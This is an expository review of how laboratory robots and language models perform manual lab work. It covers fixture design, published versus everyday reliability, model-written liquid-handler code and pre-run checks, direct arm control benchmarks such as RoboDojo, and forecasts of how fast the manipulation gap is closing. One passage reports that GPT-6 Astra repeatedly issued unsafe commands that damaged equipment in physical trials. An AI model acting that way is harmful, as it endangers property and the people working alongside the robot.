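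Brass and colleagues replaced the touches with a camera and printed markers, which fit more easily into a crowded fume hood but are less precise. The position error was about 0.4 mm and the angular error about 1°. The angular error alone can shift a point 100 mm from the marker by nearly 2 mm. The team therefore designed the objects to tolerate these errors. Each filter funnel has a handle with sloping edges that guide the gripper into place if it arrives up to 2 mm too high or too low.

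Standard containers simplify the grasp. The 2020 Liverpool robot's metal fingers had indents shaped for one type of vial, and Burger and colleagues had not seen a failed grasp in operation. By contrast, the learned policy π0.5 picked up a test tube in only 6% of the *LabDex* trials. Much of that difference comes from placement, because the *LabDex* tube could stand anywhere within an area, while each Liverpool vial stood in a predefined position.

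*Leveraging Multi-modal Sensing for Robotic Insertion Tasks in R&D Laboratories* (2023) describes a robot arm that matched a junior chemist's yield in a synthesis using only pick-and-place movements and no sensory feedback.

Automatic checks deal with some of the remaining errors. The Liverpool robot's pumps slowed as a balance showed the liquid approaching its target weight, and every batch included two control samples to reveal any drift in the results. The paracetamol system keeps washing its reactor until a chemical analysis shows it is clean. RoboCulture's arm presses a pipette against a new tip and moves in a spiral until the force drops, which means the pipette has reached the opening. This worked in all 36 trials.

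The MIT robot checks the light itself. It moves a part by a small distance Δx and measures how far the beam shifts, Δy. If the beam started a distance y from its target, the next correction is

−Δx (y + Δy) / Δy

For example, if moving a lens by 0.5 mm brings the beam from 3 mm off target to 2 mm off, the robot moves the lens another 1 mm. Repeating this correction placed the lens to within 0.074 mm, slightly better than the arm's listed precision of 0.1 mm. The method works because a camera can measure how far the beam is from its target, but no comparable signal exists for a contaminated culture.

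If someone moves a rack a few centimetres, a robot that can do the task itself will still succeed, but one that depends on a laboratory arranged for it may have to stop until someone recalibrates it. The same system can handle some changes itself and depend on the arrangement for others. RoboCulture's camera finds a well plate wherever it lies, but the tip rack needs a marker, and each new layout needs a calibration that Angers and colleagues call "fragile and time-consuming". Choi and colleagues' robot finds scattered parts, but only after people have mounted each one in a housing with a marker on it.

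A laboratory that repeats one protocol hardly needs to consider the distinction, and arranging the bench is usually the safer choice. But the distinction matters a great deal when using these runs to predict what a robot could do in an ordinary laboratory. That laboratory would have to copy the fixtures and measure its own positions, and a new protocol might require new handles and racks. Dai and colleagues showed that the arrangement can be less intrusive by using almost unmodified instruments, but their synthesis machine already automated much of the handling.

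### Breakdowns and night-time repairs

Andrew Cooper, who leads the Liverpool group, told Chemistry World that the first mobile robot took a year to go from several failures a day to runs of several days. One year into the project, he had thought it would never work. He also said that nobody can realistically eliminate all failures. Eight cameras filmed the laboratory around the clock, so an operator could often judge from home whether it was safe to restart the robot.

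*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight but still need people to fix faults at night. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or a powder shortage can stop everything. The system then alerts a sleeping graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to build a fake finger so the robots could start one of the machines.

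Many robots don't detect when something has gone wrong. *PREVENT* (2025) explains that mobile robot chemists generally proceed as if the workflow is going to plan, and adds cameras and a smell sensor to detect hazards. The Acceleration Consortium, a research group at the University of Toronto that builds automated laboratories, calls the robots' manipulation "brittle" and says that unexpected failures still prevent the laboratories from running fully autonomously around the clock.

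Continuous operation also doesn't guarantee correct results. The A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials. After outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, the journal later corrected the paper.

### Why published records look better than daily operation

Teams usually publish their best runs. The paracetamol paper presents three successes out of three, but its supplement describes seven earlier trial syntheses, four of which failed. A broken seal made a funnel overflow in one, the robot dropped a sample in another, and wrong coordinates stopped the other two. That makes six successes in ten, but the team fixed each fault before the final run, so the later success rate should be higher than 60%. Choi and colleagues likewise provide videos of two successful laser builds without giving the total number of attempts.

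Even an unreliable robot can produce a good demonstration if its developers try often enough. A robot with a 30% chance of completing a 24-hour run has an 83% chance of completing at least one in five attempts, and its developers can publish that one. A log of every attempt over a fixed period avoids this problem, so the months of errors that Burger and colleagues recorded are better evidence of their robot's reliability than its eight-day run.

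## Language models that write plans and programs for laboratory robots

People wrote and debugged most of the programs behind the long robot runs described above. Language models can now write such programs from a protocol in plain English, without choosing each movement. Developers often summarize the outcome as "an AI ran an experiment", a phrase that combines four separate achievements: the plan is scientifically sensible, the code is valid for the device, the robot carries out every step, and the experiment gives the intended result.

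### One dye dilution, four ways to fail

In a twofold serial dilution, each well of a plate ends up with half the dye concentration of the well before it. The first well holds dye and the next 11 hold 100 µL of water each. The robot moves 100 µL of dye into the second well, mixes, moves 100 µL of the mixture into the third, and continues along the row. After k transfers, the concentration should be

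C_k = C_0 / 2^k

so the last well should have 1/2,048 of the original concentration.

The plan can be wrong from the start. Protocols often write this step as "1:2", which can mean one part dye in two parts total or one part dye to two parts water. If the protocol means the first and the model uses the second, the model plans a threefold dilution instead of a twofold one. Even if the code is valid and the robot follows it exactly, the last well will be about 86 times too weak.

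A language model can turn a correct plan into code that doesn't run. If the program refers to a plate by a name the device's software doesn't recognize, the software reports an error before anything moves. This failure is easy to repair because the model can read the error message and try again.

The robot may fail to pick up a tip during the run. The OT-2 has no sensor to detect whether liquid entered the tip, so it continues the run. One missed transfer leaves only water in that well and every well after it.

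Even a completed run can give the wrong result. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent at Google to dilute four dyes twofold at each step. The robot completed the transfers, but each step diluted the dye by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.8. At 1.5 per step, the last well would have 24 times the intended concentration.

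The agent detected the error in the absorbance readings, which measure how much light each well blocks, and suggested poor mixing as the cause. A human operator then identified the specific problems from side-view video. The tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so each transfer carried forward about 69% of the dye instead of 50%. Some tips also pressed against the floor of the well, which partly blocked them. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed from bottom to top, which brought the average dilution factors to between 1.92 and 1.99, close to the target of 2. Small errors still build up over a long dilution, so at 1.92 per step the last well would be 57% too concentrated.

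A high success rate for code is therefore weak evidence that the later stages will work. R&D World describes a test of AutoLabs, a system of AI agents that writes instructions for a laboratory robot called Big Kahuna. The final version's instructions for four of the five experiments loaded every time, but the physical robot fully executed only two of the five.

### Why code leads so directly to action on a liquid handler

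In a program for a liquid handler, a well's name determines its position. Wells in a standard 96-well plate are 9 mm apart, so well D5 is always 36 mm along and 27 mm across from well A1, whose position the device has stored. The requested volume likewise determines the piston's stroke. The language model writing the program therefore doesn't have to find the plate, choose a grasp or judge a force.

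Model-written code for a liquid handler also involves no learned movement policy to transfer from simulation, so the sim-to-real gap for robot arms predicts little about whether the code will run. The main uncertainty is how the liquid behaves, as in Google's dilution.

Language models have controlled laboratory robots since at least 2023, when Coscientist connected GPT-4 to web search and an OT-2 liquid-handling robot. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coscientist corrected its own coding errors by consulting the equipment manual. Boiko and colleagues, who built Coscientist, used it to run two kinds of carbon-coupling reaction and detected the expected products, although people moved the plates by hand.

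In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for an Opentrons Flex, another liquid handler, to join DNA from a commercial kit. All three attempts produced DNA with the expected sequence, but three successes are too few to establish a high success rate.

A person gave the model the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the deck, the contents of the wells and the starting DNA concentrations. The model worked out the volumes itself. The person ran each program unchanged and passed back any error messages. Most errors involved plate names or gripper commands, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the message once.

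These physical runs succeeded more often than the model's attempts in the simulated benchmark. On the real robot, someone kept returning errors to the model until the program loaded, while in the benchmark the model did not always check its own code thoroughly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra help in the physical runs explains the difference.

AI-designed experiments have also run on a much larger scale. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In two months, their system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark.

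### Leaving the device commands to ordinary software

A language model can leave the device commands to ordinary software. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator in which a language model turns the written protocol into a structured list of steps. Software then expands each step by fixed rules, so that "wash four times" becomes 34 commands. A second language model compares the commands with the original protocol and sends back any errors for correction.

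The team tested the translator on 30 protocols for ELISA, a common laboratory test that uses antibodies to detect proteins and other substances. When GPT-5 interpreted the protocols and fixed rules generated the device commands, the system was faster and more accurate than when GPT-5 did both. GPT-5's commands tended to break rules about pipette tips and coordinates or put steps in the wrong order. This comparison isolates one part of the system, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, and supports giving the language model a smaller role.

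Choi and colleagues then used the translator to run a Bradford assay, which measures protein by a colour change, on a physical robot. The robot completed the run and the calibration standards gave a rising curve. But the five samples measured 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL, below the lowest protein standard of 5 µg/mL, which makes their concentrations less certain. The paper reports physical runs only for protocols that passed the software check on the first attempt, so the overall failure rate is unknown.

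### What checks before a run can find

Developers try to catch mistakes before the robot uses any material. Different faults in the dye dilution call for different checks:

| Fault | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The program misnames the plate | The device's software, when it loads the program |
| The program draws from an empty well | A record of the volume in each well |
| The tips don't fit into the container | A model of the deck's dimensions |
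| A tip used for dye then enters a dye-free control | A check of the code against rules for the assay |
| The robot fails to pick up a tip | A camera during the run |
| Dye settles at the bottom of the wells | An absorbance reading after the run |

Google's agent worked through VERID, software that maintains a digital twin of the robot's workspace. The twin is a continuously updated record of where everything stands, what each well contains and which tips remain. Before the robot carries out a block of code, VERID copies the record and runs the code on the copy. The record also survives interruptions, so when a communication failure stopped one run at the fourth dye, the agent continued from there instead of repeating the first three.

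In the same experiment, the agent tried to lower eight tips into a trough of dye at once. VERID rejected the move because the tips needed at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to mixing with seven tips.

That correction led to an error that VERID could not predict. Absorbance readings from the eighth channel were 28 to 47% lower than expected, as if its pipette were faulty. The agent repeated the test with the first tip left dry instead of the eighth, and the low reading moved to the first channel. The eighth channel had been correct, but the seven tips used for mixing had picked up a film of concentrated dye, which added 4.9 µL to a 12 µL dose.

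VERID tracks volumes, positions and time, but it does not simulate dye clinging to a tip or settling in a well. A calculation based on volumes alone would have predicted a perfect twofold dilution in the run that failed.

Other mistakes break none of the device's rules but ruin the experiment. Setty and colleagues gave five language models 22 rules for common assays and asked them to check 24 OT-2 programs, 13 of which contained a planted error. All five models found every planted error. They also found that two supposedly correct programs, both serial dilutions from the vendor's tutorials, reused tips wrongly. Each model raised one to three false alarms with the rules and three to eight without them. Each planted error broke a rule on the list, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find unanticipated mistakes.

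A language model that checks another model's work can also miss too many errors. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick approved so many flawed translations that the correction step barely improved accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved fewer, and its feedback raised the accuracy of two weaker translators from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. A laboratory therefore needs to test the checker on protocols with known errors before relying on its approval.

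### Catching what the software missed

Some failures become visible only once the robot starts. The camera system in *AEGIS* photographs the pipette tip at four points in each transfer and flags unusual images. In tests on recorded transfers, it detected 23 of 36 planted failures but also flagged six of ten normal wells. It found only one of six air bubbles.

In live tests, the system caught a missing tip in all five runs. It caught incomplete dispensing in three of five runs for each dye, red and yellow, and in all five when a vision-language model checked every well. With water, it caught none of five, and one of five when the model checked every well. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failed dispense, which could be too late if the same tip goes on to the next well.

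Catching a wrong result usually takes a measurement with suitable controls. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) says that its agents and laboratory robots have discovered proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on the project, describes an earlier false success. In a screen involving the muscle protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but added controls showed that the molecule did not recognize the target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. People still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

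Agents can also learn from such measurements. Delley and colleagues gave agents a fixed supply of pipette tips and wells and had them work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures from camera images. One agent, which could look at its results and plan further tests, finished with an error score of 307, where zero is perfect. A successor given the first agent's notes scored 58 on a new challenge. The notes did not help agents that had to plan everything in advance, whose error scores rose from 142 to 162. Each score comes from a single run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

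### Arms at an open bench

A program for a robot arm can include the instruction "lift the cap", but the cap's location is not stored in advance, so errors in perception and contact can affect the result. ORGANA's planner uses GPT-4 to turn a chemist's goal into a robot plan, checks the plan's syntax, and involves a person in troubleshooting. A syntax check can confirm that the instructions are well formed, but not that the gripper will hold the beaker. ORGANA's completed physical experiments are stronger evidence for the system.

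*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose among 11 types of action for an arm that prepares solutions. Before each action, software checks that the command is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment and is physically feasible. For example, it stops the arm from reaching for the pH meter while holding a test tube. A balance and the pH meter show whether the solution is approaching its target. When the system had notes from earlier trials, it finished the pH task in 48% less time, with 60% fewer blocked actions.

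### WetRobo in two laboratories

Oikawa and colleagues tested whether a coding agent could adapt a robot arm to a new bench. Their WetRobo kit includes the arm, specified laboratory equipment, basic control code, a file of written instructions and 15 recorded demonstrations of each task. People assembled the equipment and cameras, then typed a short request. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote and ran the programs without needing approval for each one. The tasks were single operations rather than complete experiments, so they tested execution, not scientific results.

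In two laboratories, Lab X and Lab Y, Codex had to remove the screw cap from a 500 mL reagent bottle. In Lab Y, it located the white cap above the magenta liquid, then moved the arm slightly along each of three axes to see how the camera images changed. These test movements give the matrix J in

Δp = J Δx

where Δx is the arm's movement in millimetres and Δp the resulting shift in the image in pixels. Solving for Δx gives the movement needed to close a gap in the image. If moving 5 mm to the right shifts the gripper by 10 pixels, for example, a gap of 30 pixels calls for a movement of 15 mm. Codex measured this relationship on the spot, so its program did not need the cameras to be in the same places as in another laboratory.

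The two laboratories differed in their grippers, lighting and number of cameras, and Codex wrote different programs for them. Lab Y's gripper could report how hard it was working, so the program used that reading and the jaw opening to confirm a grasp. Lab X's gripper could not, so its program used images and the jaw opening. The Lab X program also checked movements for collisions in MuJoCo before the arm made them. Codex first gripped the cap after 62 minutes in Lab X and 49 minutes in Lab Y. It used 41.4 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) in Lab X and 23.0 million in Lab Y.

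For comparison, the team trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on 25 demonstrations from Lab X. It removed the cap there but failed in Lab Y. This is good evidence that adapting on site can succeed where a fixed policy fails, but it doesn't show that writing code is generally better than learning from demonstrations. Codex had most of an hour to practise in Lab Y, while π0.5 received no data from that bench, where the gripper and cameras were different from Lab X's. At the Toyota Research Institute's pace of 37 seconds each, 25 new demonstrations would take about 15 minutes to record, plus time for resets and retraining, and might have been enough for π0.5 to succeed in Lab Y.

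The sample is also very small, with one adaptation trial in each laboratory. The agent's published success rates come from repeating the task in the same setting after it had succeeded, so they measure how repeatable the finished program is, not how often Codex would successfully adapt to a new laboratory.

Codex also lifted the lid of a Petri dish, although the lid sometimes slipped afterwards. Opening an incubator door was harder. In Lab X, Codex misjudged the door's angle because of shadows, and it succeeded only after measuring the door with a depth camera and testing the grip with a 5 mm pull. It could then repeat the task in about three and a half minutes. In Lab Y, Codex could not align the gripper reliably, so it stopped before touching the door and returned the arm to its starting position.

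## Language models that move robot arms directly

In direct control, a language model chooses each movement itself, whereas WetRobo's agent wrote a program. Direct control barely worked until recently. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, in which leading models completed at most 5.5% of the tasks in a standard simulated suite. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was building block towers and folding towels with physical arms.

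### The control loop

In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the model receives an instruction, images from three cameras, the angle of every joint, and the position and opening of both grippers. It outputs one command giving a target position, orientation and opening for one gripper or both. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there (inverse kinematics) and moves the arm. The model then receives new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, and outputs another command, up to 100 times.

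Suppose the gripper has to pick up a tube. The model estimates from the images that the tube is 12 cm ahead and commands a move to a point just above it. The next images show the tube a centimetre to the left of the open jaws, and the report shows that the gripper stopped 4 mm too low. The next command corrects both errors. The first estimate can therefore be rough, as long as the model detects the error and has enough turns left to correct it.

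Nobody trains the model on the robot or the task, and its weights stay fixed. People have to describe the robot to it, including the robot's reach, coordinate axes and camera positions. The model's original training may also have included robot data, as developers of closed models don't publish everything they trained on. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included material related to their benchmark.

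A language model typically takes several seconds or more to issue one command, while a learned policy may issue 30 a second. The language model therefore can't react in the middle of a movement, and GPT-6 Astra often missed objects on a moving conveyor.

### First place in simulation, with 4% on precision tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with 50 attempts at each task. The model succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on average and ranked above all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The best trained policy, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%. The table shows success rates for the five groups of tasks.

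| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Changed scenes and objects | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

GPT-6 Astra did best on tasks where the main difficulty was understanding the instruction. It arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while every trained policy succeeded in less than 5%. Trained policies did better on the tasks closest to laboratory work. GPT-6 Astra never inserted the tubes, while DM0.5 did so in 59% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, compared with 42% for the best policy. The ranking also slightly favors the language models, because they received a written description of each task and its scoring.

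The result belongs to one model. With the same interface, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.9%.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) later reported a much higher RoboDojo success rate of 81.9%. The model first studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote itself notes and helper programs, and it could then take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps alone roughly tripled the success rate, and precision tasks gained most, so the 4% partly reflects the step limit. Attempts took more than three hours on average. Failed attempts in the simulator don't wear out motors, but they can still spoil a task, as when the model knocked over the cup it was filling and could not recover the liquid.

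### Three very different results on physical arms

Zhang and colleagues also tried physical robots, but stopped because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept 33 trials covering 12 tasks, and one of these, stacking bowls, was a complete success. These trials are a selected sample, so they can't give a reliable success rate.

Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, had far better results with the same model. They let it write and run short programs during the task as well as command the arm directly. The system succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight task configurations.

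| Task | Successes | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 min |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 21 min |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28 min |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min |
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37 min |
| Fold a towel, one end at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 min |
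| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21 min |

The assembly task is the most relevant to a laboratory because the tightest pair left only 0.73 mm of clearance on each side. In one run, a tube fell over whenever the gripper released it. The model changed its grasp so that it picked the tube up at a 15° tilt and lowered it upright, then checked that it was standing before moving on.

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with 20 trials per task. Each trial ended after 40 actions. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had a mean progress score of 48.4%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Putting two of three objects in a safe, for example, scores 50% even if the robot later knocks one out. Complete success was uncommon on most tasks, although the five strongest models stacked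 the bowls in at least 70% of trials. GPT-6 Astra graded all the trials from video, including its own, so human checks would make the scores more trustworthy.

### Why the results differ

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Help beyond movement commands | Limit per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated | Task description | 100 replies | 22% success |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, simulated | Notes and programs based on demonstrations | Ten times the usual steps | 82% success |
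| Jia and colleagues, physical | Program writing, depth camera | 120 minutes | 60–100% success, depending on the task |
| Leet and colleagues, physical | None | 40 actions | 42.5% mean progress |

The two completed physical studies used the same make of arm and the same model at the same reasoning setting, so these don't explain the difference in results. The limit on actions probably explains much of it. Leet and colleagues observed that models rarely got stuck and usually made steady progress until they finished, ran out of actions or made a mistake they could not undo, such as launching a pen lid out of reach. Allowing more actions would almost certainly have raised the completion rate, but Leet and colleagues kept the limit because a robot that needs hundreds of actions for a simple job is of little practical use.

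Models also do better when they can write programs, as they did in Hickok's simulated tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote a program that fitted a plane to depth measurements of a pin in the gripper, calculated the pin's tilt, and corrected the arm's target.

The tasks differ too. When the task was to stand bottles upright, Leet and colleagues placed them so far from the robot that the arm was almost fully stretched. One bottle ended up standing in six of 180 trials, and two never did. No physical experiment has varied the limit, the tools and the tasks one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

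### The same tasks in simulation and reality

The household tasks by Yu and colleagues compare the two settings most directly. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 20 of 48 simulated attempts (41.7%) and 22 of 48 physical ones (45.8%). The number of successes was the same on ten of the 16 tasks and differed by one on the other six. On tasks that require a controlled force but no change of grip, such as pulling out a drawer or wiping a board, the model succeeded in 10 of 21 attempts in each setting. It never completed the hardest tasks in either setting, and these require the robot to let go and grip again to continue.

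This agreement is encouraging for simulated testing, but it is less precise than it looks. With 48 attempts in each setting, the 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 16 percentage points higher in simulation to 24 points higher in reality. In seven of the ten tasks where the results matched, every attempt failed in both settings. Yu and colleagues also prepared the simulation unusually well, weighing objects and adjusting friction until the objects slid as they did on the real table.

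Scoring explains at least one of the differences. In a task of lining up a plug with a socket, people judged the real attempts by eye, while the simulator applied a fixed tolerance. In the one simulated failure, the model kept refining the alignment until it ran out of turns.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

A model can fail at a physical task because it doesn't know the steps or because it can't carry them out. *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes with 40 ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a document or changing a setting. Five models first attempted the tasks by sending clicks and keystrokes directly to the computer, and then by steering a simulated robot that had to press the keys of a simulated keyboard and move a mouse.

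The models completed 31 to 39 tasks with direct input. GPT-6 Astra completed 39 directly and had the best results through a robot, completing 23 with a rigid probe and 28 with two multi-fingered hands. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11 with the probe but only 3 with the hands, so a more capable hand helps only a model that can control it. Two models completed no tasks through either robot.

Most of the loss came from small positioning errors. A simulated key registers after 2 mm of travel, and in one case the probe pushed F1 down by 1.4 mm and stopped. Such misses made up 27 to 32% of attempted inputs by the two OpenAI models and 40 to 70% by the others. The weakest models also pressed the robot's forearm against the keyboard without detecting the contact. Extra turns helped GPT-6 Astra less and less, and it completed only two more tasks with each robot between the 80th and 100th turns.

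*ROSWORLD* measures the gap between knowing how to do a task and doing it, but only in simulation, so it can't show how well a skill transfers to a real robot. It gives laboratories reason not to infer a model's bench skill from a good written protocol, or even from its skill at operating an instrument's software.

### Does direct control escape the sim-to-real gap?

A language model that never trained in a simulator has not learned to exploit the simulator's faults. But it may still score differently in simulation than on a real robot, because the simulator may make the task easier or harder.

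The experiments by Jia and colleagues suggest that feedback during the task matters more than where the training took place. The team also had GPT-6 Astra prepare programs with an existing method called ASPIRE, which refines a program in simulation and then on the robot before freezing it. The frozen programs assembled two pairs of parts in 25 of 25 simulated attempts but only two of five physical ones, and they built the pyramid in 25 of 25 simulated attempts but only one of ten physical ones. When the same model stayed in control throughout, it succeeded in all five physical attempts at the assembly and all ten at the pyramid. The frozen programs were faster, and better tuning might have improved them, but the difference in physical success rates is large. A frozen program can be affected by the reality gap even if no neural network was trained in the simulator.

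Real arms also have faults that simulators tend to omit. An arm sags under its own weight, so the gripper stops below its target. An overhead camera introduces parallax, which makes a raised object appear in the wrong place. Suppose a 10 cm tube stands 30 cm to one side of a camera hung 1 m above the bench. A model that assumes the tube's cap is at bench height will place it 3.3 cm too far out. Leet and colleagues found that sag and parallax caused trouble for every model, but the stronger ones were better at recognizing and correcting these errors.

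The stronger models also learned to test their grip by lifting instead of relying on a misleading sensor. The gripper gave the same reading when it pinched the thin wall of a bowl as when it closed on nothing. Weaker models often let go of a bowl they already held.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced larger errors in simulation, using eight pick-up tasks that GPT-6 Astra could already do. The model still succeeded in all eight when the camera images were upside down, in six when they were mirrored, in four when the direction of every coordinate axis was reversed, and in three when a random shift averaging 10 cm was added to each movement. A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one because the model can measure it once and then allow for it.

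Simulation can help such a model even without training. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a mobile robot reach for a lift button. On the real robot, this took an average of 740 seconds with only the basic controls, 348 seconds when the model was given files describing the simulated robot's geometry, and 371 seconds when it was given the record of a successful simulated attempt. The model reused the arm pose from the record and adjusted it to the real scene. In two of the three trials with the record, though, the robot first moved left, apparently because the simulated button had been on the left, and had to come back.

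The lift experiment also had a small reality gap. The simulated button lit up when pressed, but the real one was stiff and its light was unreliable, so He and colleagues counted contact with the button as success. Their results therefore don't show that the robot could press the real button.

### Faults that the model cannot correct

A robot can keep working despite sag and camera error, but other faults stop it, and most of the evidence suggests that language models handle those faults poorly. In the physical trials of *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, pressing too hard often triggered a protective stop, from which GPT-6 Astra could not recover. Two of three attempts to insert a plug with one type of arm ended this way. On another robot, finger joints stalled during repeated grasps and heated up to 62 °C, the limit the model had set for itself. Both attempts by a third robot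 to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated.

Slow reasoning can cause a fault. Leet and colleagues observed that Gemini 4 Argon sometimes took so long to choose its next move that an arm overheated while holding itself up. A simulator that pauses while the model computes would not reproduce this fault.

These limits make the 82% on RoboDojo a poor guide to physical performance on precise tasks. Across eight physical robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts at inserting a plug. Those 11 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%, but they show that the model can't simply keep trying until it succeeds, as it can in simulation.

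### What household tasks leave untested

None of these physical results includes a measured volume of liquid. GPT-6 Astra poured marbles from one cup to another in all six attempts in a study by Yu and colleagues, but marbles, unlike liquid, don't drip, wet the glass or cling to a pipette tip. Force is also largely untested. The arms in that study had no force sensors, so the tests give little indication of whether a robot could operate a hand pipette by feel.

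The evidence on placing tubes in racks is mixed. The model failed every standard simulated attempt and all three physical attempts that Zhang and colleagues kept, but it assembled parts with similar clearances when it had programs, a depth camera and plenty of time. Those assemblies took about nine minutes per pair on average, and at that pace filling a 24-place rack would take 3.7 hours. A faster version by Jia and colleagues, which groups several movements into each reply, would need about 46 minutes.

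Household tests also allow behaviour that could ruin an experiment, such as touching an object, missing and trying again. The model moved its free arm until the wrist camera had a better view into a vase, which would be risky above a row of open culture dishes.

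## How fast the manipulation gap is closing

The manipulation gap is the difference between the manual tasks a robot can do reliably and those a trained laboratory worker can do. A forecast of when it will close could refer to a benchmark score, reliable completion of one skill such as capping tubes, an unattended run of a whole protocol, or work in a laboratory that nobody has rearranged for the robot. Robots can reach these milestones years apart and in a different order. The Liverpool robot ran for eight days in 2020 because engineers had arranged the laboratory around it. Six years later, the best language model that Leet and colleagues tested averaged only 48% on tasks such as capping a pen, even with partial credit.

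A robot's success at folding laundry can depend heavily on the item. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) describe a robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human help. Another company's robots reached 95% on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A laboratory robot might likewise cap one brand of tube almost perfectly long before it can cap any tube it is given.

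### The 54-day doubling time

Leet and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the best scores on their benchmark:

log₂ S(t) = a + t / 53.9

Here S is the mean task score, t is the model's release date in days, and a is a constant. The score doubles every 53.9 days. The fit includes only models released from July to October 2026 that outscored every other model released earlier or on the same day.

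The team resampled the trial scores 20,000 times and refitted the line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days for the doubling time. The results form two clusters because Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by just 0.13 points. In the 45% of resamples where Argon sets a record, the doubling time is about 53 days. In the rest, the last record dates from September and the doubling time is about 42 days. Leaving out one record-setter at a time gives doubling times of 44.3 to 61.1 days.

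Scores on this benchmark clearly rose quickly, but the interval reflects only chance variation between trials. A different set of tasks, another arm or a higher limit on actions could give a trend outside it. Some of the apparent progress since July also comes from faster completion of tasks that earlier models could already do slowly. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, did poorly with 40 actions per attempt, but it completed every attempt at assembling two pairs of parts in the tests by Jia and colleagues, where models could write programs and take much longer.

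A longer series would be more convincing, but it is hard to build one from the research literature. Abuelsamen found that 98 of 113 papers on robot hands define success, but no two define it the same way, and only 70 give the number of trials behind a reported rate.

### Why the curve has to bend

The fitting method comes from METR, an organisation that tracks the length of software tasks AI agents can complete. Unlike task length, a percentage has an upper limit, so a score of 48.4% can double only once. The fitted curve would pass 100% after 56 days, before the end of 2026.

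A logistic curve avoids this problem because it describes the odds, S/(1 − S), which can grow without limit while the score stays below 100%. Suppose a score rises from 12% to 48%, which takes 108 days at the fitted rate. The odds then double every 39 days. At that rate, the score would take another 128 days to reach 90% and 263 days to reach 99%. Two curves that match on past scores can thus give forecasts many months apart, and four months of data can't settle which is right. The benchmark's practical ceiling may also be below 100%. If models made no progress on standing bottles upright, where attempts almost always failed, the average over six tasks could not exceed 83%.

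Laboratories care more about the failure rate. Going from 50% failure to 1% takes about 5.6 halvings (log₂ 50). Leet and colleagues did not fit the failure rate, and their scores include partial credit. The table shows how long it would take to reach various targets if the failure rate halved every 54 days or once a year. Both halving times are hypothetical.

| Target failure rate | Halvings from 50% | Halving every 54 days | Halving every year |
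|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| 1% | 5.6 | 10 months | 5.6 years |
| 0.5% (nine in ten runs of a 20-step protocol) | 6.6 | 12 months | 6.6 years |
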